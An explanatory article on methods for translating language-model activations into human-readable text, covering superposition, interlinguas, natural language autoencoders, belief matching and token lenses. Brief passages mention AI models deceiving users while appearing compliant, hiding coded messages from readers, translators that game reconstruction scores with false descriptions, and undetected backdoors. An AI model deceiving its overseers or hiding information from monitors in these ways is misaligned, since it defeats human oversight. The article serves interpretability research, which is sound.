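# Translating neural network activations into a human-readable intermediate language

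## Activations and the idea of translating them into a readable language

An activation is the vector, an ordered list of numbers, that a neural network computes at one layer while it processes one piece of input. A large language model such as Claude takes in text and produces text, but all of the work in between happens in activations, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading the raw numbers. Mechanistic interpretability studies these internal computations. One branch of the field tries to translate activations into something people can read, whether single words, dictionary entries or paragraphs of English. The translation would serve as an intermediate language between the network and its human reader.

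Much of the interest comes from AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. It also lists intentions that never show in the output among the reasons to examine a model's internals. A readable account of the activations would give an auditor something to examine. Whether such an account is possible depends first on what activations are like.

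### One sentence on its way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Given the sentence "cats chase dogs", a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If each word here is one token, the model looks up the three tokens in a table of learned vectors and gets one vector per position. In a large model, each vector is several thousand numbers long.

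These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Writing $h_\ell$ for the vectors at all positions after layer $\ell$, Barez and colleagues give the computation in a standard layer as two additions (they leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, for simplicity):

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The first addition is attention, which moves information between positions. At the position of "dogs", each attention head computes a query vector, and it computes a key vector and a value vector for every position up to and including that one. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, then scales and normalises the results into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the value vectors in proportion to those weights. If the weight on "cats" is 0.7, most of what this head adds at "dogs" comes from "cats".

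The second addition comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function to every entry (in the original design, one that sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length.

Neither step overwrites anything. The vectors after layer $\ell$ are therefore the initial embeddings plus everything that the layers so far have added:

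$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. By the middle layers, the vector at the third position may no longer mainly represent the word "dogs". It may also encode that the dogs are being chased, or that a full stop is likely to come next.

After the last layer, the model turns the last position's vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token from them. According to *Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay on models that reason in vectors instead of words, this final step loses almost all the information in the last layer. For example, in a model with 30 layers and 4,000 numbers per position, a three-word sentence produces 360,000 numbers in the residual stream, but the user sees only one token.

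### Why the single numbers mean little

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) opens with a picture of the difficulty, which shows a syntax tree beside a vector for the same sentence. The vector has about fifty entries and begins 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763.

Activations are hard to read partly because a single number in the list often has no one fixed meaning, such as how strongly the text concerns animals. Early work looked for single neurons with such meanings, but many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer, a property called polysemanticity. There is even less reason to expect each number in the residual stream to have its own meaning. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which gives the individual numbers a special status. No operation in the residual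 stream does this, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and leave the computation unchanged.

McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of letters. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, the pair CA becomes the vector [3, 1], which anyone can read. Stretching, rotating and shifting the space keeps the points for the nine possible pairs in a systematic arrangement, but neither coordinate stands for a letter any more. A network can easily undo such a transformation, but a person can't recover the letters by looking at the numbers.

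Many researchers therefore look for concepts in directions instead of coordinates. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], so "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Neither 2.6 nor 1.5 means anything alone, but someone who already knows the "dogs" vector can test for it by taking its dot product with the sum, which gives 4.75. The dot product of "dogs" with itself is 4.09. The remaining 0.66 is interference from "jump", because the two directions are not quite perpendicular.

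A space of several thousand dimensions has room for only several thousand exactly perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to encode many more features (directions that each stand for one concept) than their vectors have entries. The features then interfere with each other a little, but the extra capacity may be worth it. If the hypothesis is right, each entry helps encode many unrelated features, so we would expect to find polysemantic neurons. The hypothesis is now in dispute. The linear picture also has limits. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that do not fit single directions.

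Addition also loses word order. The sum of vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" is the same whoever does the chasing, so the network must hold something more than a bag of concepts. McCoy and colleagues test one candidate, the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky, one of the co-authors, proposed in 1990. Each word is a filler with a vector $f_i$, each grammatical position is a role with a vector $r_i$, and the code for the sentence is

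$$W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and $W$ and $b$ are a matrix and a vector that reshape the result. "Cats" as subject now contributes something different from "cats" as object.

To test this, the researchers train a model with exactly this form to imitate a network's own vectors, then replace the originals with the imitations and check whether the network still gives the right output. They report that the formula closely approximates the vectors in several small networks and seven large language models. In one edit, they start with the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and move "clever" from the subject to the object. The network's behaviour then fits "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

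This suggests that at least some activations have a structure much like that of language, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to translate them. But the researchers chose tasks from arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, where the structure is known beforehand. The fitting procedure also learns only the vectors for fillers and roles, not which fillers and roles to look for.

### Working on the vectors directly

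Researchers can study and change activations without translating them. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to answer one fixed question, such as whether the input is in French. Steering means adding a vector, often a concept's direction, to a model's activations during a run to see how the model's behaviour changes. Patching means replacing an activation with one from another run, such as a run on an altered sentence, and measuring the effect on the output.

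All of these methods start from something the researcher already has in mind. A probe trained to detect French cannot reveal that the text is a forgery. A probe can also succeed on information that the network holds but does not use, so high accuracy shows only that the information can be extracted. Steering and patching do establish cause and effect, but *InversionView* (2024), which presents a method for generating hypotheses about what an activation contains, argues that causal interventions trace the flow of information without giving direct insight into its content. A readable code is appealing because it could let researchers find out what a vector contains without deciding in advance what to look for.

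### Interlinguas in machine translation

An intermediate language of this kind is called an interlingua, a term from machine translation. Translating directly between n languages requires a separate translator for each language into every other, or n(n−1) in all. An interlingua is a single representation of meaning, so each language needs only one component that converts its sentences into the interlingua and one that generates sentences from it, or 2n in all. For twelve languages, that means 24 components instead of 132 translators. Distributed Language Translation, a Dutch project that ran from 1985 to 1990, used a version of Esperanto as the interlingua for twelve European languages.

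Designing the interlingua was always the hard part. It has to express whatever any of the languages can express, including how the concepts in a sentence relate and what role each one plays, so it has to meet more demands with each language added. Designing one proved feasible for a narrow technical domain but may be impossible for language in general. Translating twice also means that errors can occur at either step.

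In late 2016 Google described a neural translation system that seemed to have formed an interlingua, a common internal representation of meaning, without anyone designing it. After training on Japanese–English and Korean–English pairs, such a system could translate directly from Japanese to Korean, a pair on which it had never trained. An interlingua would explain this ability, although the ability alone does not show how complete the interlingua was. If the system did have one, it consisted of activations, which nobody could read.

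Translating directly between two languages takes two translators, while going through an interlingua takes four. Using an interlingua between a network and its human reader therefore doesn't reduce the number of translators unless several networks share it. The interlingua must still keep enough of the original for someone to work from it.

Machine translation systems learn from texts that people have already translated, but no such corpus exists for vectors and English. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes an experiment that worked around this. Two networks exchanged vectors about a pair of bird pictures, one of which was marked with a star that only the sender knew about, and researchers trained a classifier to identify the starred picture from the vectors alone. In effect, this method translates a vector into the situation that produced it. The essay argues that the method would fail in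 the cases that matter for safety. After the request "Please write me secure code", a vector for doing so faithfully and a vector for deceiving the user would both translate as the request.

"Synthetic interlingua" is not a standard term for a readable code of this sort, and the methods have their own names. *Neurons to Words*, for instance, describes its method as converting activations into "human-readable language", and gives a proof of concept on the first layer of a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition.

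### Putting the language inside the network

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have considered a more drastic approach than translating a finished network. They would train the network so that its own processing passes through a form people can read. One such proposal, "representational tethers", assumes a network with a bottleneck, a layer through which all information has to pass, and attaches two translators there. One turns the activation into a human representation, and the other turns that back into an activation. The human representation could be a pattern of brain activity, learned from recordings, or written language, which the author considers by far the more realistic choice.

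Besides its main task, the network then trains on two further objectives, named after terms from the study of translation. Adequacy is how close the reconstructed activation is to the original, which can be measured with an ordinary squared error. Fluency is how closely the intermediate version resembles what humans produce. Either is easy to achieve alone. A translator could achieve perfect adequacy with no fluency by using two words to stand for 0 and 1 and spelling out every activation in binary. It could also produce fluent text by ignoring the activation. A further proposal is to overwrite the original activation with the reconstructed one, so that the network does worse at its main task whenever the translation omits something it needs.

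The proposal acknowledges several difficulties. A second's worth of activations might take an hour to read. Limiting the text's length would help, but the text might then become as dense as a graduate biochemistry textbook. Limiting its difficulty as well would confine the network to thoughts that people can already follow. Competitors might turn the system off to gain performance. Fluency is also hard to measure, so a capable network could learn to satisfy the measure without writing normal language.

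Another case is the arbitrary translator. Suppose the first translator writes "blue" for every red thing and "red" for every blue one, and the second swaps them back. Adequacy is perfect and fluency hardly suffers, but the reader gets the wrong colour every time. The author doubts that a consistent code of this kind could survive across many contexts (blue flowers would start turning up in love stories) and asks for a counterexample. But the odd love story would reduce fluency only slightly, which may not be enough to correct the code.

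A similar idea came up in a discussion of prizes for work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. One participant suggested replacing some activations with natural language, so that certain layers could pass information to the next only as text. People would check that the text was relevant, meaningful and concise, and would train AI systems to do the same at scale. They might require that changes to the input lead to sensible changes in the output. Weaker models could paraphrase the text between layers, which would make it hard to pass coded messages through exact word choice.

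The participant expected a loss of capability, perhaps an enormous one, and thought much would depend on how powerful the parts between the texts could be. The cautious version has many parts, each at human level or well below it. The riskiest version has a single layer of text that splits the network into two powerful, unreadable systems. Even with small parts, the whole might behave badly although every step made sense, or a reader might not find the answer to a simple but broad question in any one place.

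A reply in the same discussion distinguished two ways of training such a system, and the choice between them matters more than the number of layers. Developers can train the parts to follow a process that people understand and endorse, hoping for good results because the process is good, or they can train the text to produce good results. The reply judged the first approach safe but limited in capability, and the second dangerous by default, because the steps may read well while nobody knows why they work. The information in the text may function differently from what its ordinary meaning suggests.

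By that standard, the overwriting step in representational tethers leans towards the dangerous course, since it lets success on the main task shape the text. Translating the activations of a finished network avoids that particular pressure, because the network runs as it did before and its performance does not depend on the text. But this also means that a wrong or incomplete text does not hurt the network's performance, so the incentive to translate well has to come from somewhere else.

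### Which language to translate into

Nearly all attempts so far work on networks that are already trained, and they differ widely in the language they translate into. The simplest choice is the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally converts the final layer's output into token scores. With the sequence A B C A B, for example, C might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 of a twelve-layer model and reach first place by the last layer. This method takes little compute and sometimes gives striking results, but its output is a ranking of single tokens. A long word such as "photoperiodism" may take several tokens, and a reader who finds only "photo" on the list cannot tell whether the activation concerns plants or cameras.

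A learned dictionary can be larger and better suited to the network. Sparse autoencoders rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a long list, and people or other models then name the entries. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes something between a dictionary and free English. The researchers teach a model a new word for a concept present in some data, have it describe the word in English, and then replace the word with the description to see whether the model behaves the same way.

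Unrestricted English is the most ambitious target language for a single model. Its grammar can distinguish cats that chase dogs from dogs that chase cats, and readers don't need a key to interpret it. Some methods train a language model to answer questions about activations. Others, such as the one in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), generate a description from which a second model tries to reconstruct the activation vector.

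English may not be able to express everything that activations represent. *Reflections on Neuralese* argues that most such vectors may have no English translation that is both short and faithful, because token vectors are so sparse in the space that much of what lies between them can't be put briefly into words. The essay discusses vectors that a model feeds back to itself in place of tokens, but it holds that any vector from the middle of a transformer is about as hard to translate. It cites an experiment in which GPT-2 small, an old model, learned to reason in such vectors and reached roughly the same performance as with tokens in a third to a tenth as many steps. This result is consistent with vectors carrying useful information that tokens drop, but it doesn't show how many words it would take to express that information. Barez and colleagues likewise define "concept" in a way that doesn't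 require a concept to have a natural human description.

The last kind of target is a code that several models share. Each model has its own activation space, so a dictionary for one model is useless for another without a mapping between the two spaces. Once a mapping exists, people can reuse one model's labels for the next with little extra work, which is the same kind of saving that first attracted translators to interlinguas.

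## What a translation would have to preserve

A readable code must meet much the same requirements whether its words come from a learned dictionary or from English. The text should contain enough information to reconstruct the activation vector, and its words should have the same meaning for a human reader as for the decoder that reconstructs the vector. The text should also correctly describe what the activation does in the network, preserve the relations between concepts and the strength of each, and be able to express concepts that nobody anticipated. Reconstruction is by far the easiest of these requirements to measure, but a code can do well on it and fail all the others.

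### Enough information to rebuild the vector

A code with only two words, "animals" and "other", would be easy to read and might never be wrong. But it would translate the vectors for a sentence about a lost dog and a sentence about a cattle market as the same word, "animals", and no decoder could recover the difference.

To measure such losses, researchers train a reconstructor, a model that predicts the original activation from the text, and compare its prediction with the original. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's method, define it in this way:

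$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the mean of all the activations. The numerator is the average squared error of the reconstructions. The denominator is the error of a decoder that always outputs the mean, regardless of the text. Perfect reconstruction therefore scores 1, outputting the mean scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

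Suppose a network produces only two activations, equally often, [3, 1] for text about a dog and [1, 3] for text about a cat. The mean is [2, 2], and each activation's squared distance from it is 1² + 1² = 2. If the reconstructor turns "dog" into [2.5, 1.5] and "cat" into [1.5, 2.5], each squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so the FVE is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

### How much a paragraph can carry

Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 3,584 numbers in its residual stream at each position. At 16 bits per number, one activation takes up 57,344 bits. A 150-token description, drawn from a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, can carry at most 150 × log₂(152,000) ≈ 2,580 bits, and only if every token is equally likely at every position, which would make the text gibberish. Ordinary English is much more predictable. At roughly 4 bits per token, 150 tokens carry about 600 bits, or about 1%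 of the activation's size.

This sounds hopeless, but many of the 57,344 bits encode fine detail that hardly affects the squared error. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, gives the smallest error that a given number of bits allows. In the simplest case, the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all $d$ directions. The best possible code of $R$ bits then gives

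$$1 - \mathrm{FVE} = 2^{-2R/d}$$

With $d$ = 3,584, the maximum of 2,580 bits would allow an FVE of about 0.63, and 600 bits would allow about 0.21.

One system trained on this model reached 0.70 with descriptions limited to 150 tokens. If the variance were spread evenly across all directions, a score of 0.70 would take about 3,110 bits, which is more than 150 tokens could encode even if they didn't have to form readable text. Under this statistical model of the activations, the variance must therefore be concentrated in relatively few directions. For example, if it were all spread evenly over about 690 directions, 600 bits would be enough.

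This calculation assumes that activations are Gaussian, which real ones are not. If they fell into tight clusters, a short text could identify the right cluster however many directions the clusters spanned. The formula also assumes the best possible code, and a language model writing English will presumably do worse. Still, the reconstructor has learned in training what activations usually look like, so the text only has to pick one out rather than spell out 3,584 numbers.

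The input also limits how much information the text needs to carry. A network computes its activations from its input, so (leaving aside random noise in the computation) an activation can't contain more information than the input. At 4 bits per token, a twenty-token sentence contains about 80 bits, and a description could identify the resulting activation just by quoting the sentence.

### Words that mean the same to the reader and the decoder

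Reconstruction uses two models, which can share a private convention. In the dog and cat example, suppose the verbalizer, the model that writes the text, swaps its two words, writing "cat" for [3, 1] and "dog" for [1, 3]. If the reconstructor doesn't change, it turns "cat" into [1.5, 2.5], the squared error rises to 4.5, and the FVE falls to −1.25. If the reconstructor swaps the words too, it turns "cat" into [2.5, 1.5], and the FVE returns to its original 0.75, even though every description is now false.

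Training on reconstruction alone rewards the two models for using words consistently with each other, but not for using them as English speakers do. Reconstruction would work just as well if both models used the same shuffled vocabulary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their reconstruction objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. To keep the text in ordinary English, they rely on how they start training and on a penalty for drifting from that starting point.

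Requiring fluent descriptions discourages a swap of "dog" and "cat" but does not rule it out. The "representational tethers" proposal suggests that it might, because a swap would sooner or later produce odd sentences such as "The cat barked at the postman". But that sentence becomes normal if "barked" and "miaowed" are swapped as well, and "a story about a lost cat" is just as fluent as "a story about a lost dog". Fluency does make some conventions harder to keep to than others, and ordinary English may be the easiest for a pair of language models, since they already know it. Researchers have tested how far trained systems keep to it by starting the training from deliberately false descriptions.

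To rule out a private convention, a criterion needs evidence from outside the pair about what people mean by the words.

### Matching a listener's beliefs

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposes a criterion that uses such evidence. In the paper, pairs of neural networks, called agents, play cooperative games and send each other vectors of 64 numbers. The game with the starred bird picture, described earlier, is one of these. The agents developed this code, called "neuralese", on their own during training because it helped them win. Under the criterion, a vector and an English phrase are translations of each other if a listener would form the same beliefs about the speaker's situation from either one.

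Let $x_a$ be what the speaker observes, $x_b$ what the listener observes and $z$ the message. The listener's belief follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\,p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z \mid x_a')\,p(x_a', x_b)}$$

In other words, the listener goes through the situations the speaker might be in and weights each one by how likely it is and how likely a speaker in it would be to send $z$. The quality of $z'$ as a translation of $z$ is then

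$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z, X_b)\,\Vert\,\beta(z', X_b)\big) \mid z, z'\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two beliefs are identical and grows as they become more different. The expectation averages this divergence over the contexts in which speakers are likely to use the two messages. To translate a vector, the method picks the human phrase with the lowest $q$.

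The exact sums are too large to compute, so Andreas and colleagues estimate $q$ from sampled situations. They need one model of which vectors the agents send in which situations, and another of which phrases people use, fitted to human descriptions or to transcripts of people playing the game. The human data rules out a translation that swaps "dog" and "cat". If people say "dog" when there is a dog, translating the agents' dog vector as "cat" gives the listener a false belief and scores badly.

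One of the paper's examples shows why the criterion compares beliefs and not the listener's actions. Language A has a name for each of three shapes, while language B has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A speaker tells a listener which shape is the target, and the listener pulls one of two levers depending on whether that shape is large or small. The hexagon and the only few-sided shape are large, and the other many-sided shape is small. If a translator renders "hexagon" as "few", the listener always pulls the right lever but believes the target is the wrong shape. If it uses "many", the listener is undecided between the hexagon and the other many-sided shape. The divergence is infinite for "few" and log 2, about 0.69, for "many", so "many" is the better translation under this criterion, even though the listener may pull the wrong lever.

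The paper also proves a limit on how much this choice can reduce the expected reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the listener always takes the best action given its beliefs, and $q$ is at most $D$, then the expected reward is at most $\sqrt{2D}$ lower than it would be if both players shared a language. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two beliefs is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ on average. Replacing one belief with the other therefore changes the expected reward of any action by at most this amount on average. The proof makes this replacement twice, once for the action that a native listener would take and once for the action that the listener takes after translation, which gives $\sqrt{2D}$. With $D$ = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. For the hexagon, the bound is about 1.18, which guarantees nothing because the reward can't exceed 1.

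The researchers tried the method on three games. In two, both players see a pair of colours or a pair of bird photographs, and the speaker has to convey which is the target. In the third, two drivers have to reach their goals on a small grid without colliding, and neither can see the other's car. The human data for this game came from 382 games between pairs of online workers, who had to imagine driving in thick fog and could send messages of one to three words.

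To test a translation, they gave a listener the translated message and two possible situations, and the listener had to pick the one the speaker had been in. The listener was a simple model fitted to human data. Its choices matched those of real people 83% of the time for colours and 77% of the time in the other two games. The researchers compared belief matching with two baselines. One picks a phrase at random. The other, "direct" translation, imitates conventional machine translation by choosing the phrase that people are most likely to use in the situations where the agent sends the vector. *Translating Neuralese* reports the following accuracies for translation from vectors into English:

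| Game | Random | Direct | Belief matching | Human speaker, no translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Birds | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Driving | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

With colours, the listener did slightly better on translated vectors than on messages from people. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents had found a better strategy than the people in the dataset and that the translation preserved it. The driving result was much weaker, at seven points above chance. Translating from English into vectors was also harder. Belief matching reached 0.73, 0.60 and 0.61 in the three games, compared with 1.00, 0.95 and 0.85 for agents that shared a code.

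Belief matching improved actual driving only slightly over direct translation. The researchers replayed one side of the human driving games, had an agent drive the other car, and translated the human messages for it. The average reward was 1.54 with belief matching and 1.49 with direct translation, and the completion rate was 67% for both. Two agents using their own code averaged 1.93 and completed 71% of their games.

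Direct translation favours whatever people say most often, and this weakness matters beyond these games. If most drivers give their absolute position and only a few give their position relative to something else, an agent that gives its relative position will seem to be giving its absolute one. Belief matching can find the rarer phrase. Andreas and colleagues prove this for an ideal case in which one group's strategy matches the agent's exactly and shares no messages with the other groups' strategies.

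Applying the criterion to a language model requires deciding what counts as the speaker's situation. In the driving game, it is a position, an orientation, a goal and a map. For an activation, the obvious candidate is the text the model has read so far, and Andreas and colleagues suggest using the method to explain which features of an input an encoder passes on to a decoder. But beliefs about the text cannot distinguish a vector for complying with a request from one for deceiving, a difficulty that *Reflections on Neuralese* raised with its example of a request for secure code.

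### What the activation does

A code that only quotes the network's input would tell the reader nothing about what the network had computed from it or was about to do. Yet its FVE would be 1, because anyone with a copy of the network could run the quoted passage through it and recover the activation. Every word would also have its ordinary meaning, and the reader would form correct beliefs about the input.

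Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a subtler case. Suppose a state is described as firing on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right vector from the first half alone. Replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only as far as the new wording shifts the reconstructed vector, whether or not the claim is true. They compare this to the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of a stick in Paris whose length once fixed what "one metre" referred to, without explaining what a metre is.

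Researchers can find out what an activation does by changing it and watching the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

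The researchers began with a replacement model, which uses 30 million features to imitate Claude's MLP layers. People can label many of these features by looking at the texts that activate them. The researchers traced the features that contributed to the answer, Austin, and found a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, along with some shortcut reasoning. This path was a hypothesis about Claude, because they had traced it in the replacement model.

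They then tested the hypothesis on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that were not capitals. Finally, they found the features for California by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

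This test is much stricter than reconstruction because the explanation's prediction could be wrong. If Claude had only memorised that "Austin" goes with "Dallas", replacing the Texas activation should have made little difference. Šekrst and Geld illustrate the contrast with two descriptions of that activation, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". Both would score equally if the reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas, but only the first describes how the model gets from Dallas to Austin.

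Interventions also have limits. The researchers manipulated features of the replacement model, though Šekrst and Geld note that the check is still partly independent because the effect appears in the original model's output. A strong enough intervention might also force an answer that the network would not normally reach by that route. Lindsey and colleagues sometimes needed larger changes to get the expected answer when the new features did not represent a US state, and they suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism. The work is also slow, and their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

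An intervention also cannot distinguish between two descriptions that predict the same result. "Texas" and "the state whose capital is Austin" would both pass the Sacramento test. Researchers can also only test a description this way if it predicts something. If the text reads "the model finds this request slightly suspicious", it is much less clear what a researcher should swap and what should happen as a result.

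### Relations and strength

A translation should preserve how concepts relate to each other, as well as the concepts themselves. The code "dog, cat, chase" names every concept in a sentence but leaves out who is chasing whom. McCoy and colleagues changed a network's behaviour by editing a vector so that "clever" described the lawyer instead of the doctor, so at least some networks use this kind of information.

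A translation with a high FVE can still lose information the network uses. Suppose the dog and cat vectors have a third entry, which is 0.2 when the animal is chasing and −0.2 when it is running away, each half of the time. This adds 0.04 to a total variance of 2. A code that conveys the first two entries perfectly and drops the third scores 1 − 0.04/2.04, or about 0.98, but its reader can't tell whether the animal is chasing or running away. FVE weights each direction by its variance, and a low-variance direction may still determine what the network does next.

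The belief test in *Translating Neuralese* would not have caught this failure either, because its model of a human listener treats a phrase as a bag of words and ignores their order. That is adequate for messages such as the two-word descriptions of birds, but would not be adequate for paragraphs about a language model's activations.

A translation would have to preserve how strongly each concept is present in the activation, which is easy to lose in English. A sparse dictionary attaches a number to each entry, so "joke 0.1" differs from "joke 4.0". If both are translated as "the user may be joking", the reader can't tell whether the concept is barely present or dominates the vector. Words like "slightly" and "strongly" help, but the writer and reader have no common scale for them.

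The usual measurement also leaves out the overall strength of an activation, meaning the vector's length. For stability, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1, which turns both [3, 1] and [30, 10] into roughly [0.95, 0.32]. This preserves the proportions within a vector, but we could not tell from even a perfect FVE whether the text had conveyed the original length.

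### Concepts nobody anticipated

A code with one word for each of a thousand subjects in a library catalogue could express subjects such as dogs and tax law well. But if a network represented that a question looked like part of a safety test, the code would have no word for this, and the translation would either omit it or substitute the nearest subject.

Larger fixed vocabularies, such as those of the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, reduce the problem but don't remove it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders' dictionaries can have unpredictable gaps. Belief matching has a similar weakness, since it chooses among phrases that people have already used. If an agent's message has no human counterpart, the method still translates it as the closest available phrase. The value of $q$ would then be high, so a researcher who checked it would have reason to doubt the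 translation.

English sentences can combine words in ways that no list contains, so they are better suited than a list to describing unexpected content. Whether a verbalizer makes use of this depends on its training. Verbalizers trained on labelled descriptions learn only from cases where researchers could already establish what an activation contained, and have to generalise from there. A model may also be unable to put some information into words at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model to set off some behaviour, which the model may not be able to name even when other techniques can detect it. They are uncertain whether their own method would find safety-relevant information of this kind.

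Reconstruction has the advantage of not needing a list of concepts. If a text leaves out something that moves the vector a long way, the error rises even if no one had thought of that concept. But FVE is an average over many activations, so a concept that appears in one activation out of ten thousand could be missing from every description and hardly change the score.

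## Learned vocabularies: sparse autoencoders and codebooks

A fixed vocabulary is the closest thing to a compact symbolic language for activations. It is a list of symbols with fixed meanings, from which a translator picks the few that apply to a given activation vector. A model's own tokens can serve as this vocabulary with almost no extra work. Researchers have also learned new vocabularies from activations and trained networks to pass their internal states through one. In October 2026, a researcher at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that such vocabularies may be unnecessary because a network's own neurons are already readable.

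### From single tokens to phrases

The logit lens treats vectors in a middle layer as if they used the same directions as vectors in the last layer. A 2026 method called the J-lens corrects for the layers in between. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, describe it and build on it. For each layer $\ell$, the J-lens estimates an average Jacobian, a matrix that records how small changes to the activation at one position affect the last layer's vectors at that position and later ones:

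$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ maps it to the last layer, where the usual normalisation and output matrix turn it into a ranking of tokens. The activation makes the model more likely to write the top-ranked tokens, either immediately or later.

The J-lens still outputs a list of single tokens. Gong and colleagues give Llama-3.1-8B an unfinished sentence that describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and the model has to name the boundary. To answer "event horizon", the model should first infer that the object is a black hole. At layer 24, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but that token could just as well begin "black coffee". Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" would not represent the phrase properly either, because "hole black" has the same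 sum.

Concept Lens first generates candidate phrases and then scores them. It takes tokens from the J-lens ranking as possible first words, shows each to the model together with the original prompt, and has the model complete the phrase. To score a phrase such as "black hole", it inserts the phrase into a fixed text containing an instruction to remember the concept, followed by the statement that the capital of France is Paris. It reads the activations during the sentence about Paris and subtracts the usual background at those positions. The remainder should mostly represent the remembered concept, because the rest of the text is the same for every candidate. The method then carries this vector over to the layer under study and compares its direction with that of the original activation. It ranks phrases and single tokens together.

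Scoring is separate from generation because a language model may write "hole" after "black" based on how often the words appear together, regardless of what the activation contains.

To check that the vectors belong to whole phrases, the researchers split ordinary words such as "airport" into two tokens and tried to recover the vector for the whole word from a bank of 500. They succeeded at least 98% of the time in all five models, while averaging the fragments' vectors worked at most 66.8% of the time. They then ran the full method on 2,400 prompts like the one about black holes. The intended concept reached the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when they started from the J-lens, and for 54.5% when they started from a different token lens. The figure for Template Lens, which needs a list of concepts in advance, was 21.7%. These scores are somewhat generous, since a concept counted as found if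 it reached the top ten at any layer in a band of middle layers.

Most failures occurred because the method never generated the right phrase as a candidate. When the researchers added that phrase to the list, it reached the top ten for 80.2–98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. The candidates come from a model that has just read the prompt, so it is presumably less likely to generate a concept that the prompt doesn't suggest, which matters if the aim is to discover something unexpected.

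The method can still reveal things that the answer does not. In one example, the model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two similar puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. Concept Lens found "contradiction between the statements" in the activations for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" in those for the consistent one.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

A network may use concepts that correspond to no token or familiar phrase, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its vocabulary from the activations themselves. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer language model with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers hoped that the network's real units of meaning were directions that combined many neurons.

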